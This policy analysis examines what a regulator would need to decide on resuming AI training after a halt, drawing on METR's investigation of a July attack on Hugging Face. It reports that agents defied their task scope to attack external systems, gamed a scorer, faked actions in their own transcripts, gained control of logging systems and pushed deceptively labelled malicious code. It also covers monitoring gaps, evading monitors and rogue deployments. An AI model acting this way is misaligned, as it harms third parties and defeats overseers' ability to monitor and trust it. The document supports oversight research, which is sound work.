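An outsider who could use only released products would have learned almost nothing about the July attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in it ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off Sol's hacking classifiers for the test. METR thinks those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though checking this was outside its scope. Tests of the public version would therefore probably have made Sol look safer than it was in OpenAI's clusters.

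A record of the agents' actions would also have been misleading, because it would have suggested that they wanted to steal the answers to their hacking test. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their chains of thought showed that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other runs stored at Hugging Face.

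This matters for lifting a halt because a company that thought the agents were trying to get the answers might secure the answers and restart. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so agents given those impossible tasks would still have had a reason to cheat.

The reasoning also showed that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. A year earlier, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credited an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with catching many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

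These findings depended on the agents not disguising their reasoning. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seem to have assumed that the scorer would ignore their reasoning, and METR doesn't know why. A later model might assume that the scorer will read it. After testing Sol in June, METR warned that models might simply be getting better at evading monitors. It said that ruling this out takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

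### Running the internal models

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to shut down. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from released products alone, because it concerns unreleased models and the monitoring around them.

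METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months, which now looks like a good forecast. But its assessment period ended on 16 March, and OpenAI researchers later said that their models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. If this began in May, METR could not have found it. A regulator deciding in August whether to allow a restart could have used the report as background, but would have needed a new assessment.

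The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could leave silently until it approved the release of its private information. That undermines the unravelling argument, which relies on outsiders noticing a silence and drawing conclusions from it. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's private findings, the public report would look the same.

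METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These are reasonable choices for a public report, but a regulator deciding about one company should also see the weak claims, labelled as weak, because it could ask for the evidence needed to settle them.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could run Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Transcripts can't replace such tests, because they record what the agents did with impossible tasks and a message board but not what the same agents would have done without them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra hundreds of times under each set of instructions,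 which allowed it to show that clearer instructions reduced Astra's out-of-scope attacks.

OpenAI had denied its own researchers access to the model too, so nobody could use it to test explanations of the attack. A regulator could require the company to keep such a model in a sealed environment where investigators can run it under supervision.

### How the account changed as the data grew

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began work at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July. They had about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board, with around 150,000 entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on their final day, the full board of 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

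On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

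OpenAI then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and provided the larger set of transcripts. This time the team traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in its data. If the agents in the data had written only 95% of the board's messages, the team would have traced 99 or more about 4% of the time.

A regulator could repeat this check with little effort, and it is much better than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant. But the check could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the main board, because the messages came from that board and OpenAI had selected the larger set by searching for agents that used it.

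After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The new data identified nearly all the authors and readers, so the team could put the agents' large joint projects in order. The team had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of these projects, but it was the name of an agent. A successor with a similar name had issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

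The team discovered only on its third visit that agents had faked actions in their own transcripts, and it found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. Its first search for deception had covered only 10 to 30 transcripts and missed the faking. If 7% of transcripts contain faked actions, a random sample of ten will include none of those transcripts almost half the time.

Some evidence was missing regardless of what METR asked for. When OpenAI replaced its server on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before then, and OpenAI assured METR that nothing critical had happened in the interval. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the record, but can't rule it out. In October, METR argued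 that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. A law on halts should probably also require companies to copy their logs before they repair anything.

The team sent OpenAI its first report based on the larger set on 19 August, a day after OpenAI announced the end of its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. A regulator that had followed OpenAI's timetable would have had to rely on a draft that covered about 30% of the activity.

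Outsiders have learned least from training records. OpenAI has promised some of these records to Apollo and METR, but the investigation of the July attack did not include training records. So far, outsiders have mostly reviewed what developers wrote about training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake that had put pressure on models' chains of thought. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews like these can't find a harmful reward that the developer has overlooked.

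### Relying on OpenAI's model to read the evidence

The investigators couldn't read most of what they had. Three people had six days to go through about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens, or nearly four million words.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for humans to check. METR says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But the agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and the investigators often had to trust the agents.

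The agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One agent missed a lot of data while making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and it expects that other errors remain.

METR also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under a harmless-looking label. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team had a second Sol agent review the case, and that agent replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, so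 having one check the other adds little.

Even more awkwardly, Sol was one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no specific sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule this out and doubts it would have noticed. METR also worried that reading about agents that helped each other might make Sol more inclined to help them too.

So the investigators had their own questions and most of the relevant records, but still depended on OpenAI for the tool that read the records. OpenAI also controlled how well the tool worked. Its hacking classifiers interfered with METR's analysis until OpenAI switched them off. It gave METR free use of the model and raised METR's processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At five million tokens per transcript, one pass through all the data would take nearly three hours at the lower limit and about 16 minutes at the higher one,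 and METR made twelve passes. OpenAI was generous, but a company could deliberately slow an investigation without refusing any request, by leaving the limits in place.

A regulator could reduce this dependence by using a model from a different developer. The company would reasonably object to sending its secrets to a rival, but a model with public weights could run on machines at the company's site. Such a model might be weaker, so the regulator would need to estimate how much it misses, for example by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and counting how many the model detects.

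METR ran a small test of its method for reconstructing the times of the agents' actions. It hid known times from the method, compared them with its estimates, and found a typical error of about 12 seconds. Testing a model's judgement of whether an agent was being deceptive is much harder, because the people who prepare the examples have to agree on the answer first.

### What staff knew and OpenAI put out of bounds

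METR learned things from talking with OpenAI's researchers that it might not have found in the records. Several told METR about the message boards that models had been setting up since May. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why agents on the board were so willing to take orders from strangers.

That remark may have been the investigation's most useful lead for deciding whether to restart training. If training had taught the agents to cooperate like this, a new run with the same rewards could teach them to do so again. METR reported the remark but did not pursue it, because its scope did not include how the behaviour arose. A regulator would need the training records to confirm the remark, and without the conversation might not think to ask for the right ones.

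OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the attack. METR's answer was broadly yes, because so many of the tasks were impossible. A company can shape an honest report in its favour by choosing the questions. The seventh question is fair and the answer is useful, but it directs attention to the test and away from the training and safeguards that the scope left out.

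OpenAI also chose the period METR could examine, which ended on 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR could not look into the next few days, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The cut-off suits an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but a regulator deciding whether containment works would care at least as much about the days that followed.

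OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, which a regulator would want to see. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI.

METR admits that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. In the Frontier Risk Report, it similarly says that the need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It stands by its conclusions in both cases.

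METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it means the report might have been more critical in places if METR hadn't needed OpenAI's goodwill. Investigators with a legal right to return wouldn't need an invitation, though they would probably still want to stay on good terms with the people they deal with every week.

### Working inside the company's systems

In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. METR used some of the findings in the Frontier Risk Report to help judge whether an agent's attempt at a rogue deployment would succeed.

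A similar pilot review at OpenAI, by one researcher each from METR and Redwood, also found new weaknesses. The researchers could study OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

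That estimate shows what inside access adds. A company could honestly report that its monitors catch 99% of planted attempts if it plants them only in monitored traffic. The earlier example of a safety case allowed the monitors and the automatic stop to fail no more than 10% of the time. If only 75% of traffic is eligible for monitoring and escape attempts are spread evenly, even perfect monitors would miss a quarter of them. At 94%, the monitors could meet the limit only by missing no more than about 4% of the attempts they covered. A model that could identify the unmonitored traffic could evade detection much more often by concentrating its attempts there.

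Both exercises were short, and both found weaknesses. This suggests that neither company had come close to finding all of its own, but it doesn't show how many were left. A regulator could get a rough idea by having two people search separately. Suppose one finds six weaknesses, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's six, so a reasonable guess is that the second person's five are about half of all the weaknesses, which makes about ten in total. Together they found eight, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both searchers will tend to find the easy ones.

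The two researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report on how it monitors its agents, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. There is a good reason not to publish instructions for evading a monitor, but a regulator would need all 61 pages, along with the results of the Hugging Face investigation into how agents had misbehaved, which was under way in the same weeks. With both, a regulator could have asked whether the monitoring would have caught what the agents did in July, which neither public report answers.

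The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. At OpenAI, staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. This arrangement is probably safer than sending the same material to an assessor's office.

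### Matching access to the decision

The access a regulator needs depends on why the work stopped. If the cause was a badly configured service, access to the company's systems is most useful, and the model's reasoning may not matter much. If a model looked for a way out of its environment, the regulator also needs transcripts, training records and the model itself. Interviews help in both cases, mainly by showing which records to ask for.

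| Access | Resumption questions it can help answer | What it has shown outsiders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a released model | Does the finished product often cause harm with its safeguards on? | Very little about the July attack, which mostly involved an unreleased model | What internal models do, and what happens with safeguards off |
| Chains of thought | Why did the model misbehave? Did it notice the test? | The agents wanted to understand the scorer, and knew the attack was outside their task | Anything the model doesn't write down |
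| Running internal models | What can the halted model do? Does the behaviour return when conditions change? | Agents at four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments | How a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Logs and transcripts | What happened, and how far did it spread? | Large-scale coordination and faked records | Erased or altered evidence; what agents would do in other conditions |
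| Training data and rewards | Is the cause of the misbehaviour still there? | Almost nothing so far, beyond reviews of developers' own analyses | Causes that nobody has thought of |
| Interviews with staff | How did the company select its evidence? Which records matter? | Unauthorised message boards since May; training that encouraged collaboration | Whether what staff say is right, until someone checks the records |
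| Work inside company systems | Do containment and monitoring hold up under attack? | New weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI; gaps in what OpenAI monitored | Whether repairs work, unless the investigators come back to test them |

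## The staff, compute and time a deciding body would need

A deciding body would need enough staff and computing power to use, at a few days' notice, whatever access the law gave it, so that its investigators could test a repair when the engineers finished it. No government has yet set up a team for this purpose, so any estimate of the staff, computing power and time required has to be based on the teams that test models now and the few inquiries they have carried out.

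### The teams that exist

The UK's AI Security Institute is the strongest public team. The technology department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In its October 2026 Budget, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Press reports don't give the period this covers, so the yearly amount is unclear. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That may be the closest any government has come to planning a team for the first days of a halt.

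The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much less money. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, a third of which is a loan from a federal technology fund. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. That estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP says CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more.

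The European Commission's AI Office has about 140 staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that its two enforcement units had a total of 71 people when the office's new powers took effect. In July the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, which the Commission could postpone or cancel if the budget fell short.

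METR relies on donations. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary of METR's announcement, puts METR's share of the grant at about $17 million. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new hires from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

The companies are far larger. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish how many of its staff work on safety, so a direct comparison isn't possible. Anthropic's computing deals come to about $137 million a day if spread over ten years, so CAISI's entire 2026 budget would cover less than three hours. A deciding body needs enough computing to run tests that the company didn't choose, but it doesn't have to match the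 company's computing, just as the FAA didn't have to match Boeing's test hours.

### What the Hugging Face investigation cost

The investigation of the July attack is the best available basis for an estimate. METR reports that three people spent six days at OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 in free model credits and worked through about 1,300 transcripts. That is 18 person-days and about $22,000 in credits per person-day.

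Without AI, they would have needed far longer. Suppose that each transcript was one million tokens long, that a token is 0.75 words, and that a person reads 120,000 words a day, which is 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break. Then

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{120{,}000} \approx 8{,}100 \text{ person-days}$$

or about 37 years of work for one person. The number of transcripts comes from METR, while the other three inputs are assumptions. One million tokens is probably too low, since transcripts often ran to many millions. At five million each, the reading would take about 185 years.

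The figure of $22,000 in credits per person-day is too high as a guide to a whole inquiry, because it leaves out the days the team spent writing and revising elsewhere. The work ran from 29 July to 26 August. If all three people had worked every day of those four weeks, they would have put in 84 person-days, and the credits would come to under $5,000 per person-day. The true figure is between the two. At IFP's rate, a person-day costs about $1,600, so the credits cost between three and 14 times as much as the staff time.

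Staff time was still the main constraint. METR ran twelve AI searches over all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, and the team didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. One of those three looked for sophisticated evasion of automated security and monitoring, which a body deciding on a restart would badly want to know about. Three more people would probably have helped a lot, while another million dollars in credits would have produced more unread analysis.

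### A budget for one decision

The budget below covers one decision on whether to lift a halt. The low estimate is for an incident involving one model, where someone misconfigured a service and the cause is fairly clear. The high estimate is for an incident involving several models, where a model looked for a way to escape containment and the cause is disputed.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 3 | 10 |
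| Staff for capability tests | 3 | 8 |
| Staff for behaviour tests | 3 | 8 |
| Staff for containment and monitoring | 4 | 10 |
| Staff for reviewing the incident | 3 | 8 |
| Staff for the safety case and recommendation | 2 | 6 |
| **Cost of all staff** | **$0.36 million** | **$3.2 million** |
| Compute for capability tests | $0.15 million | $7.5 million |
| Compute for behaviour tests | $0.25 million | $1.25 million |
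| Compute for red-teaming | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Compute for reading records | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | $0.2 million | $1 million |
| **Total** | **About $1.9 million** | **About $19.5 million** |

Most of these inputs are assumptions, though experience supports some of them. One METR employee needed three weeks to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report took almost ten weeks. Each staff member costs about $8,000 a week, based on IFP's figure of $350,000 a year and 44 working weeks.

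The computing figures assume a price of $5 per million tokens, estimated from the Hugging Face investigation. METR spent about $400,000 in credits on it, and twelve searches through 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would use 78 billion tokens. The price is rough because METR also used the credits for other analysis and the transcript length is a guess.

Both versions use 300 tasks for capability tests. The low version allows ten attempts per task at ten million tokens each, and the high version allows 100 attempts at 50 million each. For behaviour tests, the body runs the model 500 times in each of 20 or 100 situations, much as the AI Security Institute ran Astra about 500 times under each set of instructions. Red-teaming uses 100 billion tokens in the low version and 500 billion in the high version, because OpenAI said its own exercise took hundreds of billions. Reading the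 records costs what it cost METR, or ten times as much if there are ten times as many records.

The total depends most on how much effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities. Raising that effort alone from low to high increases the low budget from $1.9 million to $9.2 million. Reading more records adds $3.6 million, and heavier red-teaming adds $2 million. Extending the work from three weeks to ten adds only about $0.8 million, and using the larger staff for three weeks adds $0.6 million.

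Saving money on elicitation would be a mistake. The AI Security Institute warned in July that cheaper tests can make a model's hacking skills look weaker than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body that had money for only ten attempts might clear a model that succeeds on the fiftieth. A light test would be enough, though, if the halt had nothing to do with the model's abilities and nobody planned to make the model more capable.

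The token price matters almost as much, because it affects every computing line in the budget. Doubling it would add $1.3 million to the low budget and about $15 million to the high one. A developer probably spends much less to run its own model than it charges customers, so a law requiring it to supply computing at cost would considerably reduce the high budget. Neither budget includes further training of the halted model to see what it could learn to do. Renting 1,000 chips for that training for two weeks, at $2.50 an hour each, would add $840,000.

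Computing takes up 70% or more of the budget for a single decision in both versions here, a much larger share than in the budget IFP drew up for CAISI. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI plan. That includes about $5.7 million for computing, equal to only 8% of spending on staff and overheads. The shares differ because IFP was costing a centre that also writes standards and follows foreign AI. But if a government gave CAISI resumption decisions and kept computing at the same 8%, CAISI would run out of compute well before it had finished one hard case.

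### Compute that the developer doesn't control

Free credits made the Hugging Face investigation possible, and governments are now accepting them on a large scale. Britain's new National AI Biosecurity Initiative gets £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). This may suit a laboratory that needs the best models to study biological threats, but it would be a bad arrangement for a body that judges the donors. A company that supplies computing can usually see what its customer is running, and can let a quota run out at a bad time.

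A deciding body has to do some of its work on the company's machines, because the halted model should stay where it is. The law could make the company reserve a fixed number of chips for the inspectors throughout the halt.

The analysis is easier to move, because inspectors could run a model with public weights on their own hardware to read the records. At five million tokens each, the Hugging Face transcripts would total 6.5 billion tokens, and reading them in a day would mean processing about 75,000 tokens a second. Assuming one chip can process 2,000 tokens a second, 38 chips, or about five servers, would be enough. A regulator could own the servers and install them in a locked room at the company's site. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in 2025, has more than enough capacity, with over 5,000 chips, but sending a company's chains of thought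 to a university might be difficult. In the United States, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends a rapid expansion of secure computing for sensitive government work, which would give inspectors somewhere to take records that have to leave the building.

A public model would be independent of the developer but probably worse at reading transcripts than the developer's own model. To compensate, a body could have both models read the same sample and have people check the transcripts where the two disagreed.

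### Hiring before the halt

OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days in September. The Commission advertised its new posts in July 2026 and expects to fill them during 2027. A government that waits for a halt before it recruits will not have staff in place until long after the company or the minister wants training to resume.

Hiring to enforce a law that already exists has also been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office when it had about 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 within the year. In March 2026, CAISI was asking AI experts to express an interest in working there (Smith 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Vetting people for access to company secrets would take even longer.

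A standing team of 40 people, each working 44 weeks a year, would supply 1,760 person-weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic between them halted work at least eight times in 2026. Eight decisions of the low kind would take 360 person-weeks, about a fifth of the team's time, but eight of the high kind would take 3,200, nearly twice what the team has. Halts also bunch together, as several did in August. Three hard cases at once would need 120 people, more than the whole technical staff that the AI Security Institute reports with any certainty.

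A permanent staff of about 40 and a reserve would probably handle this best. The reserve would be university researchers, staff of nonprofit assessors and former laboratory employees who had agreed to come within days. The government would vet and train them in advance and pay them a retainer. The permanent staff would cost $14 million a year, close to CAISI's current budget.

In quiet months the permanent staff could keep a file on each large training run, watch the companies' monitoring drills and build new tests. IFP expects that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so it assigns most of the engineers to the start of the work. That may hold for tests of ability in chemistry or biology, but it looks optimistic for tests of behaviour. Models have been getting better at recognising those, and a test becomes less useful each time a developer trains on something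 like it. A deciding body should therefore expect to keep paying for new behavioural tests.

Embedded assessors would reduce the work at the start of a halt. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubts that six people can audit a laboratory, told Global Security Mag that the test of Anthropic's programme is whether the number of embedded staff grows with the models' capabilities. The same test applies to a public body, whose staffing would otherwise depend on what the models could do when the legislature last reviewed it.

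### Pay and conflicts of interest

A deciding body would have to compete with AI companies for the people it most needs. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring excellent researchers and engineers was the main limit on METR's work, and that the pay at AI companies made it harder. Hiring would be harder still for a public body with a salary cap.

Higher pay could solve some of this. If the body in the high budget tripled its pay, the all-in cost would rise to about $1 million a person and the decision would cost $6.4 million more, which is less than the budget's extra spending on capability tests. The obstacle is mainly political, since few legislatures would want to pay an inspector several times a minister's salary. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a US bill, would set up CAISI in law, extend to 2035 its parent agency's special power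 to hire technical experts, and add security rules for temporary fellows from outside government, according to congress.wiki's summary (2026).

A deciding body would benefit from staff who have worked at AI developers, but their past jobs could create conflicts of interest. According to the AI Security Institute's website, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience is surely part of why the institute's tests are good. But if the institute had to advise on whether OpenAI could restart a training run, a strict rule on former employers might bar some of its most senior staff from taking part.

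Inspectors can have three kinds of conflict of interest, and each needs different rules. Loyalty to a former employer fades, so barring inspectors from that company's cases for two or three years may be enough. Stock remains a conflict for as long as an inspector holds it, because a quick restart would benefit the company's shareholders and a slow one would benefit its rivals'. Stock in a private company can be hard to sell, so the body might have to put it in a trust or keep the inspector off every case in which the company has a stake. The hope of a future job is the hardest conflict to deal with, because an inspector earning $195,000 knows which companies could pay far more the next year.

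Banning staff from joining any frontier developer for a year after they leave would help, but it would put off applicants. The government could pay former staff during that year, which would cost about $2 million a year in salaries if ten people left annually.

Rules that bar staff from reviewing a recent employer shrink the team available for each case, and a deciding body has to plan for that. If a quarter of its 40 permanent staff had recently worked for the company under review, only 30 could take part, and the 10 excluded would probably be those who knew the company's systems best.

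METR has tightened its funding rules with experience. Barnes's post said that it would accept donations from individual laboratory employees within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers, but METR now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The AI Security Institute is among its funders, which suggests another conflict of interest for a government to consider. If the institute both funded METR and relied on its findings, METR could hardly be an independent check on the institute.

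### Who should pay

Most of the published American proposals depend on Congress. IFP wants it to raise CAISI's appropriation, and proposes a full version at $84 million a year and a limited one, for basic tests and standards, at $26 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to write CAISI into law, said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year. IFP based its figures partly on conversations with people at evaluation organisations, who would tend to favour more money for such work, but the estimates seem reasonable. Eight decisions of the low kind would cost $15 million a year, as much as CAISI's whole current budget, and eight of the high kind would cost $156 million.

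A publicly funded evaluator is vulnerable to pressure from whoever controls its budget. In June, Senator Budd's office wrote to two White House officials (*CAISI Letter*, 2026) to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If the reports are right, the government's own testers could no longer show the public that an official had ignored them. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise CAISI in law to protect its mission from political turnover. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a hostile administration could still cut its budget or, unless the law also required publication, stop it from publishing.

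IFP suggests several ways to fund CAISI if Congress is reluctant to do so. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI, or the Commerce Department could move money from elsewhere, but IFP concedes that the smaller measures wouldn't fund even the limited version. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation that could collect money from industry and philanthropy for CAISI's parent agency. A foundation could pay for fellowships quickly, but it would be a poor source of money for decisions to lift a halt, because companies would choose whether to give and how much, and might give less after a refusal to lift one.

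An advantage of philanthropic funding is that a company can't withdraw it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an October 2026 grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. That is more than CAISI's budget for the year. In July the same donor gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, which would cover one and a half investigations the size of METR's. Donors can give generously and quickly, but an evaluator could close if one large donor changed its mind, and nobody elected that donor to decide how carefully a country checks its AI companies.

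A levy on developers would follow the practice in banking and drug regulation. The money would not need a new bill in Congress each year, and no single company could withdraw its share. If six companies divided IFP's $84 million equally, each would owe $14 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on computing in two and a half hours at $137 million a day.

The design of the charge matters more than the amount. Charging for each halt would be a mistake, even though it would match costs to work, because a company that halted voluntarily or reported an incident would then be billed up to $20 million. A yearly charge based on the computing power a company uses for training would avoid this and spare small developers. It would need a rule for companies that rent their computing abroad.

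The main danger of a levy, as drug regulation shows, is that companies ask for deadlines in return for their fees. Legislators might also use the levy as a reason to cut ordinary funding, leaving the regulator no better off. And a levy doesn't raise salaries unless the law also lifts the cap on pay. These objections are good reasons to write the law carefully, but they apply at least as much to the alternatives, since companies press for speed whoever is paying.

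### The price of each week

The developer's costs during a halt are much larger than the regulator's. If a halt left 1% of Anthropic's contracted computing idle, it would cost the company about $1.4 million a day. A three-week halt would cost $29 million, compared with $1.9 million for the low review, and a ten-week halt would cost $96 million, compared with $19.5 million for the high one. The company could reduce the computing loss by moving many of the chips to other work, but losing ten weeks to a rival might hurt it far more than idle chips.

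Spending heavily to shorten a review would therefore make sense. On these assumptions, an extra $1 million that saved a single day would more than pay for itself. More inspectors can speed up work that divides easily, such as reading transcripts, but they can do little to speed up steps that must happen in sequence. The company must repair the containment before anyone can attack the repaired version, and any flaws the attackers find must then be repaired and tested again.

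Some of the delay comes from waiting for the company. METR published its report four weeks after arriving at OpenAI, and OpenAI had drafts for comments and redactions on about ten of those days. The investigators also lost time because the fuller set of transcripts didn't arrive until 15 August. A regulator with the right to demand records could have had the search for them start on the first day, and could have kept working while the company sent corrections.

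The inspectors would be under intense pressure. A company that loses millions of dollars a day will call the minister, who will ask the inspectors when they expect to finish. If they had agreed a list of required evidence before any halt began, they could say what was missing and who had it. The legal clock should also stop whenever the company owes them something, as the FDA's 30 days start only once it has a complete answer. OpenAI took five days to comment on the draft that METR submitted on 7 August, and under such a rule those days would have counted as OpenAI's delay.
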